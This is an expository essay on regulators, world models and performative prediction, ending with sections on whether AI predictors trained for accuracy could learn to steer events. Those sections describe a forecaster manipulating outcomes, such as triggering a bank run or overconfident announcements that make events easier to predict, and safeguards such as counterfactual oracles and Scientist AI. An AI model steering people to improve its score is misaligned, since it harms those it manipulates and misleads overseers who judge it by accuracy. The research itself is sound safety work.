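Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers every regulator, including those that can't observe everything. They call something a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within a chosen set of good states forever. An observer can always interpret such a regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently as new measurements come in. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the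 door is somewhere within the range where the doorstop works. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

One part of Conant and Ashby's paper is more convincing. It distinguishes regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to the causes of errors. A cow does both. It generates more heat after its blood has cooled, but it also starts warming itself when ice-cold air blows on its skin, before its blood cools. Responding to causes can in principle prevent errors completely, whereas a regulator that responds to errors has to let some happen first. This is a good reason to want prediction, but control doesn't require it.

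### A copy of the disturbance

The integral controller does contain something that resembles a forecast. When the error is zero its input stays constant, which is also how a constant disturbance behaves. Suppose instead that the weather warms the room by one more degree at every step. With g = 1 and k = 0.5, the controller never catches up, and the room ends up 2 degrees too warm. Adding a second running total, v, solves this:

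v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1 e(t)

u(t+1) = u(t) + v(t) + 0.5 e(t).

Now the input can keep changing even when the error is zero. The value of v settles at −1, so the heater's setting falls by one each step and exactly cancels the warming.

The *internal model principle* generalises this. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in the mid-1970s, according to *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*. In the form given in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017), a controller that keeps the system stable can remove the error robustly if and only if it contains a copy of the persistent part of whatever process generates the targets and disturbances. "Robustly" means that the error still goes to zero if the real system differs slightly from the engineer's model. (The paper notes that the condition may be too strong if there are disturbances but no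 changing targets.)

The result depends on this robustness requirement. If g is exactly 1 and d is exactly 7, a heater fixed at 13 keeps the room at 20 degrees without an internal model. But if g is 1.1, the room stays at 21.3 degrees, whereas an integral controller would correct the error.

The controller's internal model describes the disturbance and need not include details of the room, such as how thick the walls are. An integral controller behaves as if whatever is heating or cooling the room will continue unchanged, which is about the simplest forecast there is.

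More abstract versions of the principle cover nonlinear systems but require more assumptions. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) list the assumptions in one line of work by Wonham and others, including that the environment runs independently of the controller and that the controller eventually reaches its target from every starting state. They find another assumption hard to motivate. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation of such a result, objected that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. The author largely agreed, but replied that Wonham and colleagues consider the assumptions natural for controllers that do their job.

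### Agents with many goals

A fixed rule may be enough for a regulator that has only one task. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* describes a situation where a fixed rule would not be enough. A regulator receives some information and must decide what to store before it learns which of many tasks it faces. It must choose optimally while storing as little as possible. Suppose also that any two different probability distributions over the system's state call for different choices in at least one task. What the regulator stores must then be equivalent to the full distribution over the state, given what it has observed.

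Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a related result about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. Their agent makes one decision, based on what it can observe, and receives a payoff. They assume that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that the decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that matters to the payoff. The changes can fix or alter any of the environment's variables, with any probability. For almost all such tasks, the optimal decisions under all these changes determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of every variable that affects the payoff. Nearly optimal decisions determine an approximate causal model.

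The proof uses the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose a commuter loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting wet, so that the umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above a quarter. Now suppose something forces it to rain with a known probability q, and the commuter starts carrying the umbrella when q reaches 1/6. If p is the ordinary chance of rain, then 1/6 + (5/6)p = 1/4, so p must be 1/10. An observer can therefore work out the ordinary chance of rain from the commuter's choices. But because the theorem assumes that decisions don't affect the environment, it applies to choices like carrying an umbrella, but not to ones like turning on a heater. It shows that adapting well requires causal knowledge, but shows little about control.

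Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem covers control. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions, and uses a fixed rule to choose each action based on its goal and the history so far. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

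From the agent's choices alone, it is then possible to calculate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for n = 101 and 0.0075 for n = 10,001. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the error at n = 101 could be almost five times as large as P, so a capable agent may know very little about such events.

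The method again relies on choices between alternatives. For example, a robot might have to bet on how often a sticky door will open in ten tries. If it bets that the door will open more than six times, but bets against more than seven, the door probably opens about 70 per cent of the time. These probabilities are action-conditional predictions, so the theorem implies that an agent able to achieve enough long-term goals must have the information needed to predict the effects of its actions. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

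In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment, choose at random, or can achieve fewer goals.

The thermostat is consistent with all this. Its dial can set many goals, but each is a single temperature, and for n = 1 the formula gives no useful limit on the error. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at every goal that its first action must achieve immediately, even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. For a longer task, suppose a family wants its heating to warm the bedroom by seven and the kitchen by eight, or only the study if there isn't time for both. To do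 this well, the heating system needs to allow for how fast each room warms up. If it handled every such request nearly as well as possible, an engineer could work out those speeds from its choices.

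## What happens when people react to a prediction about them?

Predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit, but people often hear forecasts about themselves and act on them, which can change what happens. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because its depositors believe it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true.

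Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of many other jobs, then took work from employers facing strikes, which seemed to confirm the belief. The strikebreaking virtually disappeared where unions began to admit Black workers. Merton warned that people who make such predictions will cite the outcome as proof that they were right from the start. A good forecasting record therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster foresaw the events or helped to cause them.

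A prediction can also prevent the event it predicts. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy". The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for any influence of a prediction on the event predicted. In the Greek myth, Oedipus hears a prophecy that he will kill his father and marry his mother, and what he does to escape it leads him to do both.

People can also react to predictions about someone else. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, the hospital may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home. These reactions make the first model look more accurate than it is and the second look less accurate.

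### An announcement that comes true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people's reactions to forecasts make it impossible to forecast the economy accurately in public. Two papers published in 1954 replied that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wrote one, on election forecasts. The other, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, dealt with prices and distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else hears them.

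Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability p, and let f(p) be the event's actual probability once people have heard the announcement. The announcement is accurate if f(p) = p, in which case p is called a *fixed point* of f. The announcement is an input to the system, and f is a set of action-conditional predictions, one for each probability the forecaster might announce.

The 1954 result is that f always has a fixed point if it is continuous (has no jumps). Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates this with a square. You can't draw a line from its left side to its right side without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil.

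For example, suppose a concert has a 30 per cent chance of selling out if people have heard that it certainly won't. Each extra point of announced probability persuades enough people to buy tickets to add half a point:

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The only accurate announcement is 0.6. A forecaster who doesn't know f can still find 0.6 over a series of similar concerts by announcing each time the rate at which the most recent ones sold out. If the first announcement is 0.3, the next ones would be 0.45, 0.525 and so on, halving the distance to 0.6 each time.

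A forecaster who is willing to be wrong can choose from a range of probabilities. Announcing 0 gives a probability of 0.3, announcing 1 gives 0.8, and announcements in between can produce any value between those two. For instance, announcing 0.8 gives 0.7, which is 0.1 above the accurate forecast of 0.6, but the announcement is also off by 0.1. In this example, the error always equals the distance the probability moves from the accurate forecast. When people react more strongly, the forecaster can move the probability just as far with a smaller error. If raising the announcement by 0.1 above the accurate forecast raised the probability by 0.09, the error would be only 0.01.

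Steering people with a forecast requires a larger error when they do the opposite of what they hear. Suppose drivers avoid a road that they expect to be jammed, so that announcing a probability p of a jam makes the actual probability f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. The accurate announcement is 0.5. To reduce the probability to 0.2, the forecaster has to announce that a jam is certain, an error of 0.8.

### Several accurate forecasts

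A bank run can have more than one fixed point. Let the probability of a run be

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Depositors mostly ignore a small announced risk, so announcing a probability of 0.1 results in an actual probability of only 0.028. They take a large one very seriously, so announcing 0.9 results in 0.972. An announced probability p is accurate when the resulting probability, f(p), equals p. This condition gives p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 0, so the accurate announcements are 0, 0.5 and 1.

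A forecaster can announce either 0 or 1 about the same bank and be right, because no run follows the first announcement and a run follows the second. By choosing which to announce, the forecaster steers the outcome without making a forecasting error, and nobody could detect this by checking the forecasts against the outcomes. As long as depositors believe the forecaster, this is control in Dennett's sense, over two states.

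The middle fixed point is fragile. If the forecaster announces 0.45, the actual probability is about 0.425. Correcting the next announcement to 0.425 lowers the probability further, and repeated corrections lead to 0. Starting slightly above 0.5 leads to 1 in the same way. (Which fixed point a system trained to predict would favour is a separate question.)

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) relates the difference between traffic jams and bank runs to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers choosing a route. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, the main obstacle to an accurate public forecast is making an accurate private one. If everyone is a tracker, an accurate public forecast may be possible even when an accurate private one isn't,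 and the main obstacle is getting people to believe the forecaster.

The 1954 theorem shows that a fixed point exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that calculating one requires knowing f, including how far people will believe the announcement. If a forecaster keeps announcing that concerts are certain to sell out and a fifth of them don't, people will eventually stop believing the announcements, and f will flatten. The bank's forecaster can steer without this loss of credibility.

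Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on only a very narrow class of data. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows this in a more general model of an economy under uncertainty.

### Someone determined to prove the forecast wrong

The theorem also requires f to have no jumps, but this usually matters little in a large group. Each voter in a town of 10,000 either votes for a candidate or doesn't, so the candidate's share changes in jumps. But if no more than one voter changes sides at any given forecast, some forecast will be accurate to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

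Suppose someone who chooses between tea and coffee each morning is determined to defy the forecast. Let p be the announced probability of tea, and f(p) the actual probability after the person hears it. The person drinks tea if p is 0.5 or less and coffee if it is more, so f(p) jumps from 1 to 0 as p passes 0.5. No announcement is accurate, because f(p) never equals p.

This person is very easy to control, even though no public prediction of their choice can be accurate. Anyone who wants them to drink tea only has to announce that they will drink coffee. A second forecaster who hears the announcement and says nothing can easily predict the choice correctly every morning.

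A person who wants to defy a prediction may not need to be told what it is. Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that someone who knows everything the predictor knows could work out the prediction and then do the opposite. He concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if physics is deterministic and the predictor knows all the relevant facts and laws.

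Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied in 1966 that this argument assumes both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including how the chooser will try to work out the prediction, so the time each needs depends on how long the other calculates. A fast enough predictor might be able to finish against a given chooser, and a fast enough chooser against a given predictor, but it doesn't follow that both can finish in the same contest. The reply seems right about secret predictions, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to announce the prediction, because then the chooser has nothing to calculate.

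Randomising the announcement helps a little. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can learn to make random forecasts that pass a chosen set of accuracy tests, even if f has jumps and the forecaster doesn't know f in advance. With the tea drinker, the forecaster could toss a coin each morning and announce either 0.49 or 0.51. The person would then drink tea on about half the mornings, which matches the average forecast of 0.5. These forecasts would pass a test that treats 0.49 and 0.51 as almost the same. But looking at the two announcements separately would show that tea always followed 0.49 and never followed 0.51.

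### Learning and steering

Machine learning researchers traditionally assumed that a model's predictions don't affect the data it is later used on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2021) and called a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

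In their framework, a model with settings θ makes predictions about many people, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that results from using it. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a data point z, such as its squared error. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself has helped to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that results from using the first. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that results from its own use.

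The concert and bank examples show the difference. In both, the loss is the squared gap between the announced prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Announcement | Chance the concert sells out | Average loss | Chance of a bank run | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.5** | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **0.6** | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
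| **1** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |

For the concert, only 0.6 is stable. If the forecaster announces 0.6, the concert sells out 60 per cent of the time, so the forecaster has no reason to change the forecast based on the data. But the optimal announcement is 1. It raises the probability of a sell-out to 0.8, so it is wrong by 0.2, but an event with a probability of 0.8 is easier to predict than one with a probability of 0.6. For the bank, 0, 0.5 and 1 are all stable, but only 0 and 1 are optimal. Announcing 0.5 is accurate as a probability, yet it has the highest loss of any announcement. Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that, more generally, forecasts can match the observed frequencies perfectly while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

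Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they help to produce never contradict them. Companies often reach such models by retraining, or repeatedly fitting a new model to the data that resulted from the last one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and people's reactions are weak enough. For a single announced probability and squared error, retraining converges if f changes by at most a fixed fraction of a point for each one-point change in the announcement. The concert meets this condition. The bank doesn't, because near 0.5 its f rises by 1.5 points for each one-point rise in the announcement.

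A model can therefore lower its performative risk in two ways. Suppose the current model is φ and its owner considers switching to θ. Writing R(θ, φ) for the loss of θ on the data that results from using φ,

PR(θ) = R(θ, φ) + [ R(θ, θ) − R(θ, φ) ].

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the first term *learning*, because it means predicting better under current conditions. They call lowering the second term *steering*, which means changing the conditions to fit the model's predictions better. Changing the concert forecast from 0.6 to 1 would raise the first term from 0.24 to 0.40, but the second term would be −0.20, so the total would fall to 0.20.

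A forecaster may also care about the outcome itself. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, discuss American school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate in order to help those pupils. If the help works, the prediction turns out wrong, which is what the district wanted. A loss of (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the prediction and y the outcome, rewards accuracy, while a loss of 1 − y rewards only graduation.

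Kim and Perdomo model how outcomes depend on each person and on the prediction or decision made about them. They prove that a single model of this kind can guide nearly optimal decisions for many different goals, including opposite ones. Their method learns the model from data in which decisions were assigned at random, as in the randomised drug trial. So someone who can work out in advance which public forecasts will come true also knows enough to steer the outcome within the range that f allows, but a passive prediction isn't enough for either task.

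### How far a platform can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a company can steer the people who use its service. For each user u, let z(u) be the user's data as things stand, such as daily viewing time, and let z_a(u) be what the data would be if the company took action a. *Performative power* is the largest average change that any available action would cause:

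P = max over a of the average over users of E[ dist( z(u), z_a(u) ) ],

where "dist" measures how far apart two data points are. Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of news a day on a video platform. If the change to its recommendations with the largest effect would alter these figures to 14, 20 and 22, the platform's power is (4 + 0 + 8)/3, or 4 minutes.

Performative power measures how much people would change, not how well the company could choose the way they change. In the example, one viewer watches more news and another watches less, and both changes add to the total. Performative power can also be high even if the company doesn't know which action has the largest effect. High performative power therefore makes steering possible, but it doesn't show that the company controls anyone.

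Low performative power limits steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company's performative power limits how much accuracy it can gain by taking people's reactions into account instead of simply learning from current data. They also study a simple market in which people make an effort to change their data so that a model will treat them better. A monopoly has the most power, particularly if it can tailor its decisions to each user. If two companies offer perfectly interchangeable services, their power can fall to zero, because users can leave instead of adapting. How far a forecaster can steer people therefore depends on what alternatives they have as well as on how well the forecaster understands them.

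Changing people can also make it harder to learn about them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a German employment agency that tests a model in some of its job centres before using it nationwide. The model predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time, and those at high risk get training that helps them find work. The more people the agency helps this way, the less its data represent the people it hasn't reached. In the worst case, people in the test group behave as predicted while everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks good until the agency uses it more widely.

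Rodemann and colleagues derive upper limits on how much larger the model's error could be for new people than for those in the training data. They calculate one limit from the records of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, of which 1,816 (3 per cent) changed within 14 days. The limit was about 0.30. For comparison, always predicting 50 per cent gives an error of 0.69. The sample size accounted for only 0.01 of the limit, and the changed records accounted for the other 0.29. The data don't show which changes resulted from predictions, and the limit is a worst case that assumes little about how people react, so the actual difference could be much smaller.

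In Feldbaum's dual control, disturbing a system helps the controller learn how it works. The same is partly true when people react to predictions. Rodemann and colleagues suggest using the original model for new people, because retraining on the changed records weakens its guarantee. The changes are still useful for estimating how strongly other people will react.

### Reacting to a prediction one hasn't heard

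People may change their behaviour just because they believe someone has predicted it. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about rational choice. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but not what the AI had predicted.

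Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. The argument for taking only Box B is that if the AI is good at predicting people, those who do so will usually find 3 dollars in it. Suppose someone treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and thinks the AI is right with probability a. They expect 3a dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − a) dollars from taking both, so taking only Box B looks better to them if a is above two-thirds.

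The AI did not actually predict anyone's choice. In the first study, the program always "predicted" that the participant would take only Box B. Of the 100 participants who heard about an AI, 41 per cent took only Box B, compared with 26 per cent of another 100 for whom a random wheel determined the contents. In a second study of 601 people, the figures were 45 per cent with an AI and 15.3 per cent with a random generator. Across both studies, hearing about an AI multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

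Some participants in the second study first talked to a chatbot that asked about their attitudes to risk and luck. The researchers had instructed it to make people feel understood and to finish by saying it knew what they would do. The chat made no significant difference, and 42 per cent of these participants took only Box B.

The reason for the AI's effect is less clear. Naito and Shirado attribute it to people treating their own choice as evidence of what was in the box. But participants who heard about an AI on average expected it to be right about 62 or 63 per cent of the time, which is below the two-thirds needed to justify taking only Box B. Those who took one box and those who took both also had similar beliefs about its accuracy. Some who took only Box B said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI predicted, so part of the effect may have come from defiance.

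The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. A third study asked 303 people about imaginary situations. In one, an employer has predicted that a job candidate won't go to another interview and has already used that prediction to decide whether to make an offer. The candidate then chooses whether to go. People gave up the extra option, such as the other interview, in 10.6 per cent of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had made one and 36.6 per cent when a human expert had.

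In a fourth study, 201 people made the box choice five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. For half, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the others it always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share taking only Box B stayed about the same in the first group but fell in the second, to 30.6 per cent in the last round. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this pattern consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people in the second group found Box B empty every time, so they had good reason to start taking the dollar in Box A.

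## Can a system trained only to predict end up steering?

A promoter can use public forecasts to help a concert sell out. A system trained only to predict has no stake in the concert, but its developers reward it for accuracy. If its forecasts affect what happens, it may be able to improve its score by steering events toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

### What an accuracy score rewards

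Let p be the announced probability of an event and f the probability that results from announcing it. The expected squared error is

f(1 − f) + (p − f)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even if the announcement is accurate. It is largest when f is 0.5 and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. The second term is the inaccuracy of the announcement.

For the concert, where f = 0.3 + 0.5p, the sum simplifies to 0.30 − 0.10p. The error is therefore lowest at p = 1, where it is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the accurate announcement of 0.6.

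For the bank, the score doesn't favour either outcome, since announcing 0 and announcing 1 both have an error of zero, but this tie depends on the symmetry of the example. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts bank runs, with

f = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The accurate announcements are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. But announcing that a run is certain raises its probability to 0.946 and has an error of 0.054, the lowest of any announcement. The best of the low announcements, about 0.03, has an error of 0.078. A system that found the best-scoring announcement would therefore start a bank run, because these depositors are slightly more predictable when they panic.

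Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, as long as their reports don't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when reports do affect the outcome, the best-scoring announcement can be inaccurate under every strictly proper rule, even if there is only one accurate announcement. For events with two possible outcomes, they found rules that bring the best-scoring announcement arbitrarily close to accuracy. But under these rules, the same small misreport lowers the score far more at some probabilities than at others, and forecasters still score better by choosing either the highest or the lowest of the accurate announcements. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

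### Optimising over the effect of an announcement

Whether a system acts on this incentive depends on how developers train it. If p rises slightly, the expected error changes at the rate

2(p − f) + f′(1 − 2p),

where f′ is how fast the event's probability rises with p. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the first part is learning and the second is steering. At an accurate announcement the first part is zero, so an accurate announcement between 0 and 1 can have the lowest error only if f′ is zero or p is exactly 0.5. For the concert at p = 0.6, the rate is 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.1, so raising the announcement still reduces the error.

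Ordinary training uses only the first part. The training program treats each recorded outcome as given and adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to that outcome. It stops adjusting when p = f, even if another announcement would score better.

To include the second part, either developers would have to let the system try different announcements in public and reinforce those that turned out to have low errors, or the system would have to search a model of f for the announcement with the best score. Reinforcement learning on live public forecasts is an example of the first method, but reinforcement learning on questions that were settled before the system answered them is not, because no answer can change a past event.

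The incentive is also weak when announcements have little effect. If f = 0.3 + 0.2p, the accurate announcement is 0.375 and the best-scoring one is 0.333, but switching to the latter reduces the expected error by only about 0.001. The loss of accuracy can be larger when the influence is stronger. Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best-scoring report in 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes. The Euclidean distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10.

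### Drift through retraining

Retraining can change outcomes greatly even if nothing in the process compares one outcome with another. For the first bank, repeated retraining moves the forecast to 0 or 1, depending on which side of 0.5 it starts on. From either 0.45 or 0.55, eight rounds reduce the expected error from about 0.245 to almost zero, so the developers would see steady improvement.

This drift requires only that each new model's training data include outcomes affected by the previous model's announcements. It need not end at the most predictable outcome. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, retraining from a forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.1, although announcing that a run is certain would score better.

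Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that training of this kind could be safer, because it doesn't optimise the choice between accurate predictions for any goal. The choice depends on accidents such as the starting point. That removes one reason to expect manipulation, but depositors could still be harmed if the first forecast happened to be 0.55.

A rising accuracy score can mislead people even if the system is not retrained. Naito and Shirado's AI became more accurate without changing its predictions, and they warn that ongoing use could make AI systems seem increasingly capable when they have not improved.

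### Selection among trained models

A company can also end up with a steering forecaster by choosing between models that nobody trained to steer. Suppose it tests one model in each of two cities. One always announces a 0.6 chance that a concert will sell out, and the other always announces 1. The company keeps the second because its average error is 0.20 instead of 0.24. (The difference is small enough that it would take more than 400 concerts in each city to detect it reliably.)

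The test favours steering only because each model's score depends on concerts that its own announcements affected. If both models made forecasts for the same concerts and the public heard only the first model's, the second model would have an average error of 0.40 and the company would reject it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the effect of selection experimentally. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and training reveals it if a capable enough learner would act on it. In their simplest task, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. The model can therefore make a larger error now to make a later prediction easier.

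Models trained in the ordinary way almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then used *population-based training*, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. In large populations, the models often learned to make the high prediction, even though the measure of performance was the same. They did so more often when selection was more frequent.

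Selection isn't always necessary for steering. In a second task, an agent could give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. Its training counted only the current reward, so it should never have made this trade. But agents trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method and no selection made it 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually repeats its last action tends to make the trade just after having made it before, when rewards are higher, so the trade looks better than it is. Ortega and colleagues' model made a similar mistake with the prize and the frog when it treated its own choice as evidence about the box.

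Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose system predicts what readers will click. They assumed that showing an article increases interest in its topic and drives away readers who dislike it. Selection made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. At the same level of accuracy, selection caused larger changes than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, which suggests that a model has to predict fairly well before it can exploit its influence.

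The proposed remedy was to keep moving the models between copies of the environment, so that any change a model causes benefits its successor instead of the model itself. This worked well in the two simple tasks but not on the simulated news site.

These experiments used tiny models, and Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations calculated the best reports without training a model. Both show how the incentive works, but not whether today's large language models act on it. Naito and Shirado's recent study tested how people respond to predictions, not how a model learns to make them.

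### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an *oracle*. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on oracles tried to stop their predictions from affecting what they predict, for example by asking about a world that the oracle can't influence. In another such design, the *counterfactual oracle*, developers seal a random sample of the answers, say a tenth, until the outcome is known, and use only those answers for training. A sealed answer can't affect the outcome because nobody reads it in time, so training doesn't reward the oracle for trying to change the event.

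The drawback is that the oracle learns to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecast. Suppose the concert has a 40 per cent chance of selling out without a forecast. The oracle learns to answer 0.4, but if the promoter publishes this answer, the chance rises to 0.5. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that once someone has read the answer, it no longer describes the world the reader is in. The answer may still be useful to a promoter who wants to know how the concert would do without a forecast.

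Sealing also has to block every way the answers could affect the outcome. If two oracles forecast the same concerts and their developers seal the answers on different days, each oracle's training data will include concerts affected by the other's published forecasts. The developers would need to seal both answers at the same time.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design called Scientist AI, meant to help with science and check the plans of other AIs without having goals of its own. They acknowledged that when several predictions would each come true if announced, even a purely predictive AI might in effect be free to choose among them.

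*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the design further. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data and some broad starting assumptions. The data distinguish facts from claims, so "the bank is insolvent" becomes "a newspaper said the bank is insolvent" unless someone has verified it directly. This is meant to make the Predictor explain what people say instead of imitating them and picking up their goals.

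No part of the training may reward or select a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on live outcomes and choosing between versions by their accuracy after release. Outcomes observed later can be used only as data for a new training run. The Predictor also has to treat a published answer as an intervention, in Pearl's sense. For the bank, it would estimate the probability of a bank run after each possible announcement, instead of choosing one itself.

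A separate program, the Scaffold, then uses explicit rules to choose what to publish. If several announcements would be accurate, it might choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. For the first bank, that would be the announcement of a zero chance of a run. If none would be accurate, as with the defiant tea drinker, it can choose the one that comes closest. The published forecast still steers the depositors, but people wrote the rules for choosing it and can inspect them.

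The Scaffold can also use the Predictor to block dangerous actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. The system compares the predicted consequences with safety limits before allowing the installation. The paper recommends combining this comparison with independent checks, since the Predictor is only one part of a safe system.

### Could a dangerous Predictor arise by accident?

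One objection is that training might produce a harmful Predictor even if nothing rewards harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. The Predictor would have to keep underestimating the danger of a whole series of actions to get them past the safety check, and few possible Predictors make errors in such a pattern. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

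Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they don't measure either. The theorem therefore gives conditions that would make the design safe, but doesn't show that they hold.

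The argument about coordinated errors doesn't cover bank runs. A single announcement can start one, and if the announcement is accurate, the Predictor has made no error. Only the Scaffold's rule for choosing what to publish can protect against such cases.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical test for whether a Predictor favours some consequences over others. A Predictor passes if relabelling future outcomes, without changing their initial probabilities, relabels its answers in the same way. In one example, a number starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the Predictor announces a chance of going up between a quarter and three-quarters, that becomes the actual chance. A Predictor could push the number towards 10 by announcing a high chance of going up whenever the number was below 10 and a low chance whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate. The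 test rules this out, because swapping up and down would turn the target into −10. But it doesn't rule out pushing the number towards 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped.

The Scientist AI paper says that its training requirement would be hard to verify by observing the system from outside. It also accepts that a Predictor might have internal knowledge that it can't express in words, and it leaves open whether the safety argument still holds when several Predictors interact. It specifies what the data preparation must achieve but gives no finished method. The case for Scientist AI therefore rests on theory so far. Its most convincing part is the ban on training signals that depend on an answer's consequences, because such signals reward steering in the concert example and in Krueger and colleagues' first task.

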